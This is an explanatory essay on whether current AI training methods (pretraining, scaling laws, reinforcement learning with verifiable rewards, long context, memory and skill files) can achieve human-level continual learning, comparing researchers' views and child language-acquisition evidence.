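# Can frontier AI companies reach human-level learning with their current methods, and how do research groups come to agree?

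## How today's leading models are trained, and what is disputed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make in much the same way. They train a network on a very large body of text, refine it by rewarding successful work, and then release it. Nothing inside the released model changes, so in that sense it does not keep learning as a person does throughout a job. Researchers disagree about whether more training of the same kind will make up for this or whether the method itself has to change.

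Training changes the model's weights, also called parameters. These are numbers that determine how the network responds to an input, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.

### Predicting the next token

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Because the text itself supplies the correct token, nobody has to label it, and companies can use nearly all the text they can get. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that choosing pretraining data was simple because the answer was to use everything.

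Cross-entropy loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared, and researchers average this over many tokens. Suppose the text "She put the kettle" continues "on the stove", and the model gave "on" a probability of 0.8, "the" 0.5 and "stove" 0.25. The three losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 0.77. If the model had given "stove" a probability of 0.5, the average would have been 0.54. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which is impossible with real text because a passage can often continue in more than one way (the kettle could have gone on the hob). Some researchers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. For the average of 0.77, perplexity is about 2.15, the same uncertainty as a choice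 between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

Developers try to lower a model's loss because they hope that a network cannot get good at predicting the next line of a proof or a program without learning something about proofs and programs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes loss as the company's main gauge of progress in pretraining, but concedes that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about.

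### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each network's loss on text it had not been trained on. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the parameters, the data or the computing power ("compute"), as long as the other two were not limiting the model. The curve was a power law, meaning that each doubling multiplied the loss by the same factor, about 0.95 for parameters. For compute the exponent was 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute if the curve held that far. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

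Later work writes the flattening into the formula. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. As *Fast and Simplex* (2025) explains the terms, E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size and the third the penalty for limited data. As N and D grow, both penalties shrink and the loss approaches E. Pachocki admits that OpenAI does not know where that floor lies for its own data.

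A company can also use the scaling laws to decide how to divide its compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues thought that most extra compute should go into a bigger network. With ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised this advice using new measurements on models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size for four different lengths of time and found the best combination of size and data for every budget. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, each a little over threefold for ten times the compute. The revision meant that text was scarcer than it had seemed, and *Fast and Simplex* describes the supply of good tokens as an emerging bottleneck.

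Scaling laws appeal to companies because they help predict the results of an expensive training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. But these laws are fitted curves, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that their slope differs between experimental regimes. It recommends treating any scaling law as a local empirical model. A scaling law for loss also predicts only a larger model's expected loss, not which tasks the model will be able to do.

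In the 2020 results, larger networks needed fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach a given loss, so sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance) improved with size. The scaling laws do not show how close this improvement brings networks to human efficiency.

### Learning from graded attempts

A newly pretrained model continues text, which does not necessarily answer a question helpfully, so companies train it further on narrower material and with other signals. For some years the main added signal was human approval. People rated the model's answers, and training adjusted the weights to favor the kind of answer they preferred. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with an automatic check.

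The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check. It writes an attempt, often a very long one. For a math problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for a coding task, it runs the code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. A penalty term reduces how far the model drifts from a reference version of itself.

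In one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, the model attempts the same problem several times and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 (the full method also rescales these figures). If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the rewards do not change the weights. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve, which is a good reason to start with one that has already learned a great deal in pretraining.

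The grade comes at the end but applies to everything before it. Sutskever describes a model taking thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it has a solution to grade, after which the single score serves as the training signal for every step, the useful ones and the wasted ones alike. This uses a lot of compute for a small amount of learning per attempt. (He adds that companies now spend more compute on this stage than on pretraining, but his source for that is talk on social media.)

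*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) summarises evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leads models to write longer chains of reasoning before they answer, and that they solve complex problems much better as a result. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning adds greatly to what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity, so the gain does not show up in the pretraining loss. The AI publication Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but observes that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

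### Why the weights then stay fixed

After training, the company releases the model and stops adjusting it. If a user tells a chatbot that its answer was wrong, the correction becomes part of the conversation, but the model's weights don't change. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that when conditions change, human experts have to build a new model with new data.

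Companies freeze the weights for several reasons. Training on new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if every user reaction altered the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says that people trust a system to work today because it worked yesterday, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. Continued learning would also complicate safety testing, because a test result applies only to the weights as they were on the day of the test. Solving catastrophic forgetting would therefore not by itself lead companies to unfreeze their models, because commercial and safety obstacles would remain.

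A released model can use the text it is given, up to a limit called its context window. This limit is counted in tokens and covers everything the model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments mostly had a window of 1,024 tokens. By January 2026, according to Transformer, several companies offered windows of between one and two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. From the text in the window, a model can pick up a user's preferences or the rules of an unfamiliar task, which researchers call in-context learning. The model loses what it picked up when the session ends, unless the product has saved notes to put back into the window next time.

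For a model to learn anything more lasting, the company has to train it again. Transformer's article describes how developers blend older data with new to limit forgetting, so its claim that they must retrain a model on everything it had already learned plus the new material is too strong. Retraining produces a new version with its own fixed weights, which replaces the last. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented that model as the company's best AI system yet, and the page now directs readers to a later one. Dupoux and colleagues think most of the learning takes place outside the model, in the work of the engineers who choose the data and design the training, though a customer who sees the product keep improving might reasonably suppose that it is learning from use.

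### Three views, and why two of them blur

In this dispute, human-level learning means acquiring new skills about as fast, reliably and lastingly as a capable person does, across many kinds of work. The sufficiency view is that scaling up and routinely improving the current approach will be enough to reach it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, holds something close to this view. The extension view is that the current approach will get there once researchers add one or a few new ideas. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, fits this second view because he expects a major update to the algorithms. He estimates that the field is three to five big papers away from solving continual learning, which is the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill from experience without losing what came before.

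According to the replacement view, human-level learning needs a different learning principle, a different architecture or a different source of training signal. Its best-known advocates include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, his co-authors Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, and two leading reinforcement learning researchers, Richard Sutton and David Silver. Sutton and Silver want reinforcement learning to produce a model's intelligence, not just refine it. Sutskever is closest to this group. He believes that current models generalise far worse than people do and that the remedy is a machine-learning principle he declines to describe.

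Academic researchers had worked on continual learning for decades, but the question reached a wide audience only in 2025. On 2 June Patel published the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, in which he called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck to artificial general intelligence, and on 25 November he released his interview with Sutskever. Between those dates, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested publicly that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution during 2026.

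People often confuse the sufficiency and extension views, understandably, because "the current approach" has changed during the debate. In 2023 it meant pretraining plus comparatively light fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on reasoning arrived at scale only in 2024, with OpenAI's model o1. Someone who said in 2023 that pretraining would never yield good reasoning without a further training method held an extension view. If the same person is satisfied with the methods of 2026, they now hold a sufficiency view without having changed their mind. They can cite the reasoning models as evidence that they were right, but so can an opponent who said in 2023 that companies only needed to keep scaling, since o1 and its successors took a great deal of compute.

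Earlier GPT releases each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. The article attributes this to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance, and it expects growth in pretraining to resume. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as showing that nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, and that pretraining itself began improving again with GPT-5.3. The figures cover only one company, and he mentions a concern that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted them. If he is even roughly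 right, the claim that "scaling works" referred to pretraining in 2023 but mostly to the work done after it two years later.

It is hard to say whether the 2024 addition was a new idea or a routine improvement. The algorithms descend from work of 2017 or earlier, and rewarding a model for correct answers is not an unusual idea. But Patel points out in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that even this seemingly simple step took about two years from the launch of GPT-4, with a great deal of engineering and many discarded alternatives.

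The two views can be distinguished only if "the current approach" has a fixed meaning. A workable definition is the method companies used at the end of 2026, which was to pretrain a model on very large datasets, then apply reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, then deploy it with weights that do not change during use. Under this definition, longer context windows, more practice problems and better automatic graders are routine improvements. A model that kept updating its weights during use would go beyond routine improvement. It would extend the current approach if the updates built on a pretrained language model of the familiar kind, and replace it if some other way of learning took the place of pretraining.

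Several prominent statements are still hard to classify. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might scale up to artificial general intelligence "with some innovation", and he gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. He does not say how much innovation would count as a big idea. Amodei's remark about continual learning is similarly ambiguous, because a problem can prove easier than it seems either when larger models no longer have it or when someone finds a new method that solves it.

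## What human-level learning would mean

Solving continual learning would not necessarily make AI models learn the way people do. Keeping what one has learned is only one of four abilities that people in this debate tend to treat as one. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel divided poor generalisation into two problems: models need far more data than people, and it is hard to teach them anything without a score that a program can check. He described the second problem as "more like continual learning", although a system could keep learning for years and depend on such scores throughout.

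### Four abilities that can come apart

Continual learning means keeping old skills while adding new ones. Sample efficiency is about how many examples or hours of practice each new skill takes. Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those in training, as when a bookkeeper who learned on a bakery's accounts can also do a dentist's. The last ability is learning without an external grader, when the learner has to work out from events, or from talking to a colleague, whether it is getting better.

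A learner can have one of these abilities without having all the others. A system that updated its weights every night and never forgot anything, but needed five thousand invoices before it could process one correctly, would be a continual learner with very poor sample efficiency. A chatbot can pick up an invented card game from three examples, but it loses the game when the session ends. Memorising a phone number after hearing it once is very sample-efficient, but it doesn't generalise to anything else. Large language models can answer new questions, so they generalise to some degree, but only after reading trillions of words. A violinist practising alone can hear her own wrong notes, yet may need ten years to play well. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Transformer describes, mastered chess without human games to copy, but it had a perfect external grader because the rules determine who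 has won.

These abilities affect one another. A learner that generalises well needs fewer examples because it can apply one lesson to many cases. A learner that can judge its own work does not have to wait for the final result. In reinforcement learning, a value function provides this judgment by estimating, partway through a task, how well things are going. Sutskever's example is a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong. He told Patel that value functions should make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything a system can do with one it can also do without one, only more slowly. Poor generalisation seems to him a much more fundamental problem.

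### Learning any job instead of knowing every job

Sutskever thinks the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has given researchers the wrong target. By his account, people adopted it in reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs, which could do only one thing, so it came to mean a system that could do everything. Pretraining reinforced this idea because more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once. But he told Patel that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to acquire more.

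Sutskever would like to build something closer to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and can go off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job. Patel restated the goal as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than a finished mind that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Patel associated the finished mind with OpenAI's charter, which he loosely paraphrased as describing a system that can do everything a human can.

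A system can meet one definition and fail the other. A frozen model that did every existing job well would have all the finished skills but could not learn, so it would start to go out of date as soon as a tax code or a programming library changed. Sutskever's student could learn but would at first be useless at almost every job. Finished skills are also easier to test, because the examiner only has to set tasks. Testing the ability to learn means finding work that is new to the system and tracking how fast it improves, and such work is hard to find for a model that has read much of the internet.

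Sutskever's target is too easy to meet, though, if it sets no limits on time or help. An AI company can already take a job that its model does badly, collect examples, build practice tasks with automatic graders and train a new version. If "can learn any job" allows for a year of work by two hundred engineers, the company and its model together may come close to qualifying. Requiring the system to learn at a capable person's pace, with about as much help as a person gets, would rule this out.

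### A driver, a recruit and three harder cases

Sutskever credits LeCun with the observation that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. That may be optimistic, since a writer for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours in Florida to qualify for a license. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, so the ratio of real miles is above 100,000 to one. This ratio overstates the gap because 200 million is how far the system has driven so far, not how far it had to drive to match a new driver, and new drivers aren't very good.

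The teenager does well on all four abilities. Teenagers need only a short period of practice, retain the skill, apply it to unfamiliar roads, and correct much of their driving themselves. Sutskever says that learners sense immediately how badly they are driving and need no teacher to tell them. I would not push this too far, since a parent in the passenger seat also gives a fair amount of feedback.

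A new employee is a better test of learning over months. Patel guesses that recruits at Sutskever's company are productive on balance within six months, or about a thousand working hours, on top of twenty-odd years of upbringing and education. Their mentors talk to them, show them code and explain how they think, without a curriculum that scores each lesson. A model that starts with better skills might be more useful than the recruit in the first week, but if it is no more useful by the sixth month, it has learned less.

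Now suppose the recruit remembers nothing from one day to the next, but keeps excellent notes and reads them every morning. Facts are easy to write down, such as who runs payroll and which server fails on Fridays. Skills are harder because the recruit has to put them into words. AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s, as Transformer recounts, when they asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked whatever the doctors could not explain. The notes also take longer to read as they accumulate. But if the recruit somehow improved as fast as everyone else and kept the improvement, it would be odd to say they hadn't learned just because everything was in a notebook.

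The same goes for a frozen model with a context window long enough to hold the original record of its work and not just notes on it. Fixed weights do not disqualify it. It fails only if reading the record improves it less than doing the work improves a person, or if the record does not fit. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) puts the speech a young child hears at 100,000 to 1 million words a month. A window of two million tokens holds about 1.5 million words, so the speech alone would fill it in six weeks to fifteen months, and it would fill sooner if it also had to hold what the child sees.

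Many copies of a model could master common work as fast as a person does by pooling their learning, even if each copy's sample efficiency is poor. If a person masters a task in ten attempts and a model needs ten thousand, a thousand copies making ten attempts each will master it in the same time, provided their developer can combine what they learn. Patel argues that if each copy learned only as well as a person, the copies together would amount to a superintelligence, because one model would be learning every job in the economy at once, and people cannot merge their minds. Pooling helps less where experience is scarce. Thousands of copies may handle insurance claims, but perhaps only one works for a particular family firm, and it cannot learn from the others how the owner likes things done.

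### How many words a child needs

Researchers have the best figures on both sides for language. At the monthly rates above, a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words by age three. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a rough total of 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age.

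Developers routinely train even openly available models on trillions of words. The smaller of two research models in *Reading Without a Reader* (160 million parameters) was trained on the equivalent of about 230 billion words, more than 2,000 times the 13-year-old's total. It scored 74% on BLiMP, a grammar test of 67,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, and the model is right if it gives the correct one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual adults score about 90%.

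Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge, an academic competition, has tested how well models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million words in one category and 100 million in another. Children take in about 10 million words in their first two to five years and roughly 100 million by age 12, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025).

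A design called GPT-BERT got the best BLiMP scores in Bazin and colleagues' review, 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. That is close to the adult figure, but BLiMP mostly covers common grammar. On a harder test of constructions that children learn despite rarely hearing them, a model trained on 10 million words got 65%. Models hardly beat chance at judging how to form questions, and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help.

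The 2025 competition also had mixed results. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. The entries still fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A paper at the accompanying workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means. No competition entry in the 100-million-word category beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner.

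For 2026 the organisers added a category that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that scored 11 points above its baseline and ranked first when submitted. Edman and Fraser improved the training text by having a large language model summarise and translate it. The word limit covers the text this larger model wrote, but not the far larger amount of text that model learned from. Adults who already know a language give children comparable help by simplifying it, so the method isn't obviously unfair. But it makes the result weak evidence that 100 million ordinary words are enough.

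Researchers disagree about what the competition has demonstrated. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that is plausible for a human mind. Bazin and colleagues think the models still need more data than a human gets to do well consistently. They also object that a model may go over its text ten times, turning 100 million words into a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The harder tests seem to me to settle this disagreement only for syntax, where models trained on as many words as a child hears have not yet matched a child's competence.

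The gap may also widen as children grow. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* compares vocabulary growth with the amount of language heard or read. It finds that children learn more from each additional word over time, while language models do not, even when they train on speech addressed to children. If that is right, no fixed ratio between a child's words and a model's tokens can describe the difference, because children also get better at learning.

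### What the word count leaves out

A child who hears the word "cup" usually has a cup in view and a parent who responds, while a model trained on text gets only the word. For this reason, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* warns that comparing the number of words a child hears with the number a model is trained on may mislead. *Baby Scale* (2026) gives this warning some support. It covers models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between six months and three years of age. As the data grew, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text did. One would expect the loss of the surrounding scene to matter most in those two areas.

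Adding sight and conversation to a model's training should help if they account for the gap, but so far it has helped very little. Gul and colleagues report that no 2025 competition entry using images beat the organisers' baselines, and that no model trained by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only ones. However, there was only one image entry, and Charpentier and colleagues accept that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held entrants back. Captioned photographs also convey far less than a child experiences. Children born blind are a better reason to doubt that the senses explain everything, because they also learn to talk, with far less sensory data, although they can still hear, touch and get answers.

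Comparing word counts also leaves out computation, and a child may do more of it per sentence than a language model does. Sutskever acknowledges that human neurons may compute more than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to reproduce. Gul and colleagues note that, by some estimates, BabyLM entries use less computation than a child's brain has available.

Evolution is the more serious complication. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the human brain, and Transformer mentions that newborns only minutes old already prefer blobs arranged like a face to other patterns. Sutskever finds the case for an evolved head start strong in vision, hearing and movement. He remembers being able to recognise cars at the age of five, probably well enough to drive, after a life spent mostly in his parents' house. On this view, the teenager's ten hours of practice come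 at the end of a much longer process that began with evolution. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to Transformer that people may be better than AI only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. They would have no such advantage in predicting how a protein folds.

Evolution may even have supplied the internal grader. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever infers that emotions, hard-coded by evolution, help steer the human value function. The case is weak evidence for this, because it is a single example told from memory and brain damage rarely affects only one function.

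Language is an awkward subject for the comparison because linguists have argued since the 1960s over how much of it is inborn. Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without innate constraints. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results don't settle whether a learner needs such constraints.

### Pretraining as evolution and childhood

If people start with an inheritance, perhaps a model should too. Patel asked Sutskever about two suggestions that others have made, that pretraining corresponds to a person's first 13 to 18 years or to evolution. On either view, the trillions of words would count as part of the model's formation, which the developer pays for once and every copy shares. The fair comparison would then be how many examples a pretrained model and an educated adult each need to learn something new.

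Some evidence suggests that pretraining produces an ability to learn as well as a store of knowledge. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's small datasets did not reliably acquire in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the necessary internal mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The chatbot can learn a card game from three examples because it did a great deal of slow learning beforehand, which is roughly what one would expect from the comparison with evolution.

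Sutskever accepts that pretraining is an attempt to do what both childhood and evolution do for humans, but he doubts that it has any real human counterpart. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, yet understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. This counts against comparing pretraining to childhood, but less against comparing it to evolution, since nobody expects evolution to use data efficiently.

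Sutskever answered the evolutionary objection by pointing to mathematics and coding. An inherited head start could explain why people are good at things that mattered to their ancestors for millions of years, such as walking. But people also learn reliably in fields that did not exist until recently, for which evolution cannot have prepared them. He concluded that people probably have better machine learning, "period". Patel remarked that models already outperform the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but asked whether they are also better at learning. Sutskever replied that these fields, mathematics and coding above all, suggest that people learn well because of something fundamental, and probably not because of a complicated inheritance.

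The argument rules out inherited knowledge of Python, but not inherited abilities that Python draws on, such as language, planning and a sense of when an approach is going badly. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, so these fields may suit human minds better than their recent origin suggests. Marblestone's point could then hold for coding as well as for faces. Sutskever might answer that models lack a general ability to learn, wherever people got theirs. But that claim depends on how many problems a student and a pretrained model each need to reach the same standard in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and he gives no figures for either.

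## Learning without changing the model's weights

A model with frozen weights can get better at a task during a conversation. OpenAI first demonstrated this with GPT-3 in 2020, according to Transformer, and developers have since built a set of workarounds on it. All of them change the text the model works from and leave its weights unchanged.

### How text can do the work of training

Suppose a firm files its invoices under codes it made up. A clerk pastes three coded invoices into a chatbot, then a fourth without a code. For every token of the three examples, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the software running the model stores. When the model reaches the fourth invoice, each layer also computes a query for each new token, compares it with the stored keys, and mixes the matching values into its calculation, with the closest matches counting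 most. Researchers call this attention. If the fourth invoice is for a train ticket, the stored numbers for an earlier taxi receipt and its code will probably count heavily. The model's weights are the same for every customer, but the answer depends on both the weights and the stored numbers.

Current models can easily copy a filing code from three examples. *CL-bench* (2026) is a harder test. Models must learn something new from the material supplied and apply it correctly. According to *From Context to Skills* (2026), some tasks involve an unfamiliar system of rules or a long procedure, and others require the model to find a pattern in data. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the figure is out of date. But GPT-5.1 already had everything it needed in its context window, so better search could not have helped.

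### What a year of work would take to store

The simplest way for a model to retain experience is to keep all of it in its context window. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes this as a possible route to continual learning and estimates that a year of work experience comes to about 35 million tokens, assuming 30,000 tokens of reading and six hours of thinking at the speed of speech every day, including weekends. At 10,000 tokens an hour, a 2,000-hour work year comes to 20 million tokens.

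As plain text, 20 million tokens take up less than 100 megabytes. The keys and values take up far more. In a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, a single token needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 megabytes (the first 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value). The year comes to about 6.6 terabytes for one worker. With ordinary attention, the model also has to go through all of it again for every token it writes. A screen recording would be much worse. Epoch AI allows 250 tokens an image and two images a second, at which rate a million-token window lasts about half an hour and the working year needs 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2 petabytes.

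Engineers have greatly reduced these figures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two methods. The model compresses the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and in some layers it then uses sparse attention, comparing each query with only a selection of those entries. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* gives the resulting storage as roughly 2% of what a conventional design with 8 heads needs, which would bring the year down to about 130 gigabytes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that also shares entries between layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. The part of its storage that grows with the text takes 890 bytes a token, or 18 gigabytes for the year, partly because the model has only 40 layers. Computation has fallen too. Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million adds only a quarter to the work of producing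 the next token.

Eighteen gigabytes is not much, yet the model still accepts only one million tokens, a twentieth of the year, so storage is evidently not the only obstacle. Epoch AI mentions Vending Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which models sometimes lose track of what they are doing, and lose large sums of money, well before their context windows are full. Compression also has a drawback, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, because the model keeps older text only in compressed form. A detail from March may no longer be precise enough to use in October.

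Selective notes reduce the total much further. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical task that uses about 500,000 tokens of context and produces about 1,000 tokens of memories. At that rate, the notes for the whole year total 40,000 tokens. They take up 13 gigabytes in the conventional design and 36 megabytes at 890 bytes per token. A million-token window could hold 25 years of these notes, though they would be useful only if they contained what the agent later needed.

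### Search, summaries and skill files

Most products combine several ways of choosing what goes into the model's context window. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and puts them in the window ahead of the question. A chatbot that searches the web does much the same thing.

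When an agent (a model that acts through software tools) nears the limit of its context window, it summarizes its decisions, the files it has changed and the remaining tasks, then continues from that summary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes hours of work being condensed this way into a few thousand tokens. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude condense past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it at the start of the next conversation. Coding agents also load a standing file about the project at the start of every session.

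A skill is a folder of written instructions for a procedure, sometimes with scripts or templates. Anthropic published the format in December 2025, and OpenAI's coding agent can also load it. The agent initially sees only each skill's name and a one-line description, and it opens the rest if the skill seems to apply. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) print a skill that their software compiled from a small model's successful runs in a simulated household. It has eight steps for cooling an item and putting it away, and most of the steps include what the agent should observe if the step has worked.

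Good instructions help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skill files that people had written. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, which models already know well from pretraining. When agents wrote their own files, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files on the three combinations tested. Some never opened the files, some used up effort on writing them that they needed for the task, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

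This is a poor test of learning from experience, because the agents wrote their instructions before doing the work. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found a similar weakness on investment tasks, but suggests that self-written skills might still be useful if the agent could keep, test and correct them over many episodes. *Skill∞* (2026) supports this idea. Its method for automatically improving skill files scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% with human-written files, 45.5% with no files and 42.9% with files that an agent wrote unaided.

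Chalef and colleagues had a strong model attempt tasks, turned its verified runs into skills, and gave the skills to three weaker models, whose pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points. The researchers work for Zep AI, which sells the software. The weaker models attempted the same tasks as the strong one, and most of the gain came on tasks it had solved, so the result may show little more than that a worked solution helps a model solve the same problem. In the simulated household, though, skills compiled from a small model's own runs helped at least as much as earlier researchers had reported for repeated fine-tuning.

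### Notes and retraining in the same tests

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compares eight ways of updating a model as its tasks change, mostly with Qwen3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters. Two of the methods change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and drops items in a playbook of advice. Four methods retrain all the weights, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning. The other two compress context into a small add-on or into temporary weight changes.

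In the first test, the model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The same happened with ACE, slightly less severely. Only one method, a form of self-distillation, ended at or above the starting score in all three subjects. It trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version.

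The set-up probably accounts for some of this forgetting. Each text method carried a single prompt or playbook from subject to subject, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A normal agent would keep its finance notes in a separate file and open them for finance questions, but Harrington and colleagues tested neither separate files nor retrieval. Their three subjects also have little in common, so studying finance could hardly make a learner better at biology. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa makes the general point that putting unrelated problems in a sequence gives a model nothing to learn from one to the next.

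Notes worked worst for learning faint patterns. Harrington and colleagues had the model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. No single report reveals much. GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis, and its accuracy on later years fell. ACE fitted past years better but did not help predict future ones. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, compared with about half for the untrained model, but each year's test had only 50 reports, so the lead is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the reinforcement learning methods also failed, so changing the weights did not guarantee success.

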